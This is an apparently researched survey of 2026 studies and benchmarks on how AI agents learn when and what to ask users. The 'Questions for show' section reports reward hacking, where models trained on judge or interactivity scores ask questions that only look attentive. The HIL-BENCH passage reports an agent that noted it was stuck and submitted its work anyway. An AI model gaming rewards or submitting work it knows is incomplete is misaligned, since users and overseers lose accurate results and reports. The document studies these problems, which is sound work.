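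M R, Cherep and colleagues used a simpler reward for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026). They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail and then had to write a complete description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

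This method discounts guesses by having the model attempt each request 32 times and crediting each attempt only for doing better than the average. A guess the model makes in every attempt, such as that the sky is blue, therefore earns no credit.

Training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% with the same number of questions. The gain came from better questions rather than better guesses, since without questions the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The reward had trained it to choose good questions within a fixed number, not to judge how many it needed.

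### Comparing the same task with and without a question

CLEAT, also from October, estimates what a question adds to the result. It trains two models together: the agent that does the task, and a small "controller" that predicts which questions will help. The training works as follows:

1. A separate language model, or a fixed list, suggests up to six pieces of information that may be missing.
2. From the same point in the conversation, and with the same hidden user goal, the agent finishes the task five times. It simply proceeds twice. It first gets an answer to a question favored by the controller twice, and to a different question once, in case the controller has overlooked something useful.
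3. The difference in average results is the estimated value of each question.
4. The controller learns to predict these differences, and the agent learns from the results of all five runs.

The comparison in the third step is:

ĝ(h, z) = Ū(ask about z) − Ū(proceed)

Here h is the conversation so far, z is the missing information, and Ū is the average score of the runs. An agent that proceeds may still ask its own questions, so the formula measures what the added question contributes beyond what the agent would have done anyway.

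Suppose the user wants fiscal quarters, and an agent that doesn't ask has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. As in the earlier example of whether to ask, the invented scores are 100 for the right report and 20 for the wrong one, with 5 points deducted for a question.

| First step | Scores | Average | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 and 20 | 60 | n/a |
| Ask about the quarter | 95 and 95 | 95 | +35 |
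| Ask about the font | 15 | 15 | −45 |

The estimate for the font is misleading because it comes from one run, in which the agent happened to guess the wrong quarter. If it had guessed correctly, the estimate would have been +35. Over many runs, the value of asking about the font would average −5, which is the user's effort. The controller has to learn from many such comparisons to average out the luck.

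The method also accounts for lucky guesses. The two runs that proceed are compared with each other, so the lucky guess gains 80 and the unlucky one loses 80. Guessing therefore earns nothing on average, while asking about the quarter earns 35.

The value of a question can change as the agent improves. If the agent learns to look up the quarter in last year's board report, it scores 100 every time by proceeding without asking, and asking is worth −5. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the controller during training. When they stopped updating it, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

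With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had a higher average score than 13 other approaches in all ten settings tested. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. It correctly classified requests as complete or incomplete 84.0% of the time, against 77.5% for the best alternative. Other leads were within the variation between runs, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom support. The paper doesn't report an average number of questions, but in one test the agent asked at least one question for 85.6% of the incomplete requests.

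The results also support judging questions by their effect on the task. When the researchers instead used information gain to choose which questions to try during training, scores fell in all six settings they tested, including from 35.0% to 23.3% on airline tasks.

CLEAT can only compare questions about items on its list of missing information, so the controller can't recommend asking about anything else. CLEAT subtracts the user's effort only when a benchmark specifies it. If it subtracts nothing, the controller recommends any question with a predicted benefit above zero.

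### Questions for show

Rewarding a model for asking questions can teach it to look attentive without learning anything useful. CollabLLM runs this risk because its reward includes an interactivity score from an AI judge. On average, interactivity improved by 46.3% and task performance by 18.5%. This doesn't prove that the extra questions were useless, but a model trained on an interactivity score should be expected to score well on it.

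The June study tested the problem more directly by replacing its reward with an AI judge's rating of each question's quality. On retail tasks, the success rate was 18.3% with either the resulting clarifier or the original. On airline tasks, it was 8.0% with the new clarifier, compared with 17.3% with the one trained on the information-gain reward and 14.3% with no clarifier. The airline test had only 50 tasks, but the result suggests that questions an AI judge rates highly can still make the agent less successful.

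Rewards based on a simulated user's replies have another loophole. If the simulated user reveals the whole goal whatever the agent asks, "Can you tell me more?" earns the same reward as a precise question. The June researchers therefore trained with a simulated user that gave details only when a question was specific and relevant.

### New users and new tasks

A model may also adapt to the habits of the simulated user it trains with. STaR-GATE's success rate fell from 72% to 65% and 62% when other language models played the user. CLEAT used the same language model to play the user in training and in its tests, so its results don't show how well it would perform with a different one.

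The skill transfers to new tasks to some extent. The June clarifier trained only on retail tasks but raised average success on airline tasks from 24.5% to 29.9%. CLEAT had the highest scores on two kinds of puzzle it hadn't trained on. CollabLLM's training on coding also carried over to a reading test, but part of what it learned was simply to ask more often. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, while the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

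The gains may also shrink as models get stronger. On the problems with missing facts, CLEAT beat training on results alone by 8.7 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. All the models these studies trained were small by 2026 standards.

The best evidence that such training helps real people comes from a preregistered study by M R and colleagues with 76 participants. Each participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for a similar image, then answered questions until they chose to stop. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images were also slightly closer to the photographs.

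The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer. Some participants may have stopped sooner because each question took more effort, not only because they had said enough. The model asked a question every turn, so the study tested its choice of questions but not its judgment about whether to ask.

The participants could also look back at the photograph whenever they answered. The user who wants a sales report has no finished version to consult, so even a well-chosen question may be harder to answer.

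## How well current agents ask

Tests published during 2026 show how well larger models ask, and scores on one of those tests rose sharply between April and December.

### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) started with 300 tasks that strong models could already do, half code repairs and half database queries. Trained annotators then built three to five gaps into each task. Some gaps are missing facts, such as a query that must count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Others are ambiguous phrases, such as "countries in the Middle East", or contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

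The agent has to close every gap to pass, and it can't guess or look up the answers. It can question a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the full answer. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question".

Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts work, as with the separate columns for gross and net sales in the finance database. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database and 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

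The benchmark's main measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap.
- Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent closes by asking.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sales report has four gaps and the agent asks five questions. Three of the questions each close a different gap, so the agent's precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its Ask-F1 is 0.9 / 1.35, or about 67%. An agent that closes all four gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%. A simple average of precision and recall would give that agent 54%.

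These were the first results on the database tasks. The pass rates are again pass@3.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |

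The models did worse on code. Claude Opus 4.6 again had the highest pass rate, at only 9%, and no model closed more than 36% of the gaps. Across both kinds of task, pass rates were 75–89% with full information and at most 24% when the models had to choose what to ask.

The pass rates understate how well agents ask, because one missed gap fails the whole attempt. If an agent closes each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it closes all four in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it has a 36% chance of passing at least once, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

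Models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 often did notice, but in nearly half of one class of failures it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Similarly, in *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios, every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was only judging whether an action called for a question. Testing only an agent's judgment about when to ask will therefore overstate how careful it is when acting.

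Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and got a final bonus for the share of gaps it had found. Without counting the bonus, asking a question raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. Training improved precision, recall and pass rates on new tasks. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions about code, and vice versa. Each test used only 30 tasks, but the transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than which facts database queries tend to omit.

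### How the scores rose

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested the same kind of task in complete coding products instead of a research setup. With default settings, pass@3 was 7% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and 3% for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The products had tools for asking questions but seldom used them, partly because their built-in instructions discouraged questions once implementation had begun.

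The researchers then rewrote the instructions and added a simpler question tool, without retraining either model. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded mainly to strong wording, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording helped Claude Code less, which improved more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the code held the answer.

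That change suits a benchmark in which the code never contains the answer. In an office, it would make an agent ask which quarter the board uses when it could check last quarter's report on the shared drive. Even with the best instructions, all the products missed many gaps and did much worse than with full information.

As of December 5, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these two are too close to rank. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.00.

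The table doesn't name its metric, but the scores show that it is pass@3. The top two correspond to exactly 239 and 232 of the 300 tasks, and an Ask-F1 score would match a whole number of tasks only by chance. GPT-5.4 scores 9.67 in the table, which is close to its average pass@3 of about 9% in the April paper. Its Ask-F1 in that paper was above 30% on both kinds of task.

Some scores on the current leaderboard differ from those in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from about 24% to 38.33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 20% to 35.33. Scale Labs gives no reason for the change and, in its commentary, still calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best model, with 24%. The fairest way to measure progress is therefore to compare scores within the current leaderboard, where the best is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the paper's score for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be more than three times as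 high.

A doubling in less than a year is still a large improvement, and the top scores are now in the range that the spring's models reached with full information. But three features of the test make 80% sound better than it would feel to a user:

- A user normally gets one attempt. If the three attempts were independent, a pass@3 of 77% would mean that a single attempt succeeds about 39% of the time. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably higher, but it is below 77%.
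- Every task has gaps, and the instructions tell the agent that a colleague is available for questions. Pass@3 doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so a high score doesn't rule out an agent that asks far too many.
- Two thirds of the tasks are public. Developers may have trained on them or on similar ones, which the Qwen experiment suggests would raise scores.

### Whether agents ask the right questions

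Two benchmarks from the autumn looked at what agents ask about. One of them, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 74 tasks on websites, such as booking a trip or comparing products. A language model played 44 people, including retirees and busy managers, and rewrote each task in the words such a person might use. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with the rewritten requests.

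The table shows how often each model asked at least one question and how many of its questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Total questions | About something left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 54% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 49% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 5% | 40% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 31% | 65 | 42% |
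| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3% | 27% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 23% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3% | 17% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 6% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1% | 3% | 9 | 33% |

Of the 609 questions, 53% were about something the user had already said, 24% were about an omitted requirement, and 23% were about neither. GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each model's questions covered about 25 omitted requirements.

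Some of the repeats were reasonable. On action tasks, many users asked to review a step before the agent took it, and the agents then mostly asked for confirmation. The models also asked questions more often before acting on a website than when gathering information, where a mistake does less harm. But users left out the most detail on information tasks, where most models hardly asked questions.

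Better questions would have prevented only part of the loss. In 60% of the cases where the rewritten request lowered the score, the agent had used what the user said but still got some of it wrong. In 17%, it lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. The model took about nine more steps per task and met 42% of the requirements, down from 43%.

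*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., November 2026) tests whether agents can tell a decisive fact from one that merely sounds important. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses, in which an "operator" knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, van 1 has to be back by 10:00 and van 2 by 10:40, but only van 1's deadline changes the best plan. The two facts look alike, so the agent has to think through its plan to see which one to ask about.

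Because these are mathematical planning problems, a solver can calculate what it costs not to know a fact. Each plan has a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret of not knowing a fact is:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is 0 and the question is not worth asking. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so its regret is 0. The price of maltose does change the recipe, and its regret is 0.09. Unlike the value of information, which is an average, regret is based on the worst case, so it doesn't depend on estimates of the probabilities.

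The table shows the share of hidden facts that three models had learned before they submitted their first plan.

| Model | Decisive facts, all tasks | Look-alikes, all tasks | Decisive facts, 17 large tasks | Look-alikes, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |

The models' questions slightly favored decisive facts overall but not on the large tasks, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions on those. A fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash's on 98%. When the models had all the facts from the start, the figure was 5–28%.

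Asking is harder in Ask2Decide than in a real office because the operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A real dispatcher would probably answer "Is anything unusual today?" by mentioning both vans. The benchmark therefore shows that agents are poor at working out which fact they need, but it probably understates what they could learn from a cooperative person.

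### Simulated users don't answer like people

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They compared these with sessions in which a language model given an ordinary prompt played the operator.

| | People | Simulated operator |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |
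| First plans that were impossible to carry out | 33% | 49% |
| Final plans that were impossible to carry out | 8% | 6% |

When a plan was wrong, people often only said so or gave a hint. The simulated operator nearly always explained the error, so an agent that had asked nothing could still repair its plan. But the agent's first plans were worse with the simulated operator than with people, so simulation doesn't always make the agent look better.

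The participants weren't experts and had no stake in the plan. A user who needs the sales report on Thursday might explain a mistake more fully, or might be in even more of a hurry. The 43% figure may therefore not hold in other settings, but people clearly don't always supply the fact an agent needs.

Researchers can miss this problem even when they check their simulated users. The simulated user in *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, passed 86 of 89 manual checks. The checkers failed any reply that left part of a question unanswered, so a simulated user does well by answering more thoroughly than many people would. Li and colleagues cite a study by Xuhui Zhou and others in which 451 people took the place of simulated customers. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

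Simulated users can also make questions look less useful than they are. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% conflicted with it. In one task, the agent asked which year the request was for, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. The agent failed all four times, but passed when it was given the original request and didn't ask. This also explains why forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask lowered its score on complete action requests from 58% to 47%.

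Every score from such a test therefore measures how well an agent works with one particular simulated user. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench always knows the answer and gives it in full, so the top scores of nearly 80% probably overstate how well the same agents would do with busy people. The same doubt applies to LHAW, Ambig-SWE and most other tests of clarification. Comparisons between agents that face the same simulated user are safer, though a very forthcoming simulated user favors agents that act first and wait for corrections.

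Large gaps are also more trustworthy than small ones. When Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to reply more like people did, some scores rose and others fell, but the agent's first plans were still far worse than when it had all the facts.

### What happens in everyday use

Records of real use don't involve simulated users, but they also don't contain a right answer to compare with. The largest set comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers Claude Code. These were the most common reasons Claude Code stopped and the most common reasons people interrupted it, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

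| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
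| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Some choices between approaches may also settle part of the goal. Whether to report sales by region or by product, for example, decides whether the board can use the report, while the choice between a bar chart and a line chart is only about means. In nearly a third of the interruptions, people stepped in to supply context or corrections, and a well-timed question from the agent might have prevented some of these.

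Anthropic also examined 500,000 sessions by task complexity. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more as tasks became more complex, but their interruptions rose more slowly than its questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

This suggests that Claude Code has some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic notes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude itself classified the reasons and the task difficulty, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. The data cover one company's product, used mostly for software, from late 2025 to early 2026. The agent asked more when tasks were harder, but the data don't measure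 whether it asked about the right things.

### Testing for common ground itself

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) proposes judging common ground by what an agent and a person accomplish together, because counting questions can't show whether they have come to understand each other.

Their test, from February 2026, uses the same kind of puzzle as their later study of recorded moves. A Helper describes the target pattern to a Worker, who builds it, and either the person or the AI system can be the Helper. Each pair solves four puzzles after a practice round. The puzzles use the same pieces in different arrangements, so a pair that builds common ground should need fewer words and make fewer mistakes over time. In half the pairs, the Helper gets a picture of the Worker's progress after each message, while the other pairs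 have only their messages.

Forty people in the UK took the test with GPT-4.1, ten in each combination of role and view. The results matched research on human pairs in one respect, which was that pairs with a shared view got the pattern exactly right significantly more often. They differed in two others:

- Accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles, with or without the shared view.
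- Pairs without the shared view didn't use significantly more words than the others. People working together normally talk more when they can't see each other's work, to make up for what they are missing.

The second result is especially relevant to text agents, because a user usually can't see the agent's work either. If neither says more to compensate, misunderstandings will last until the user sees the finished work. The people may have been partly responsible, since Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made less effort to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

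With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, and it used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model at the time. It also had only four rounds, while Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram pairs had six with the same figures. The test would be more informative with late-2026 models, especially those near the top of the HiL-Bench leaderboard. An agent could score well on HiL-Bench by asking good questions within each task and still need the user to explain "the quarterly sales report" from the beginning every time.
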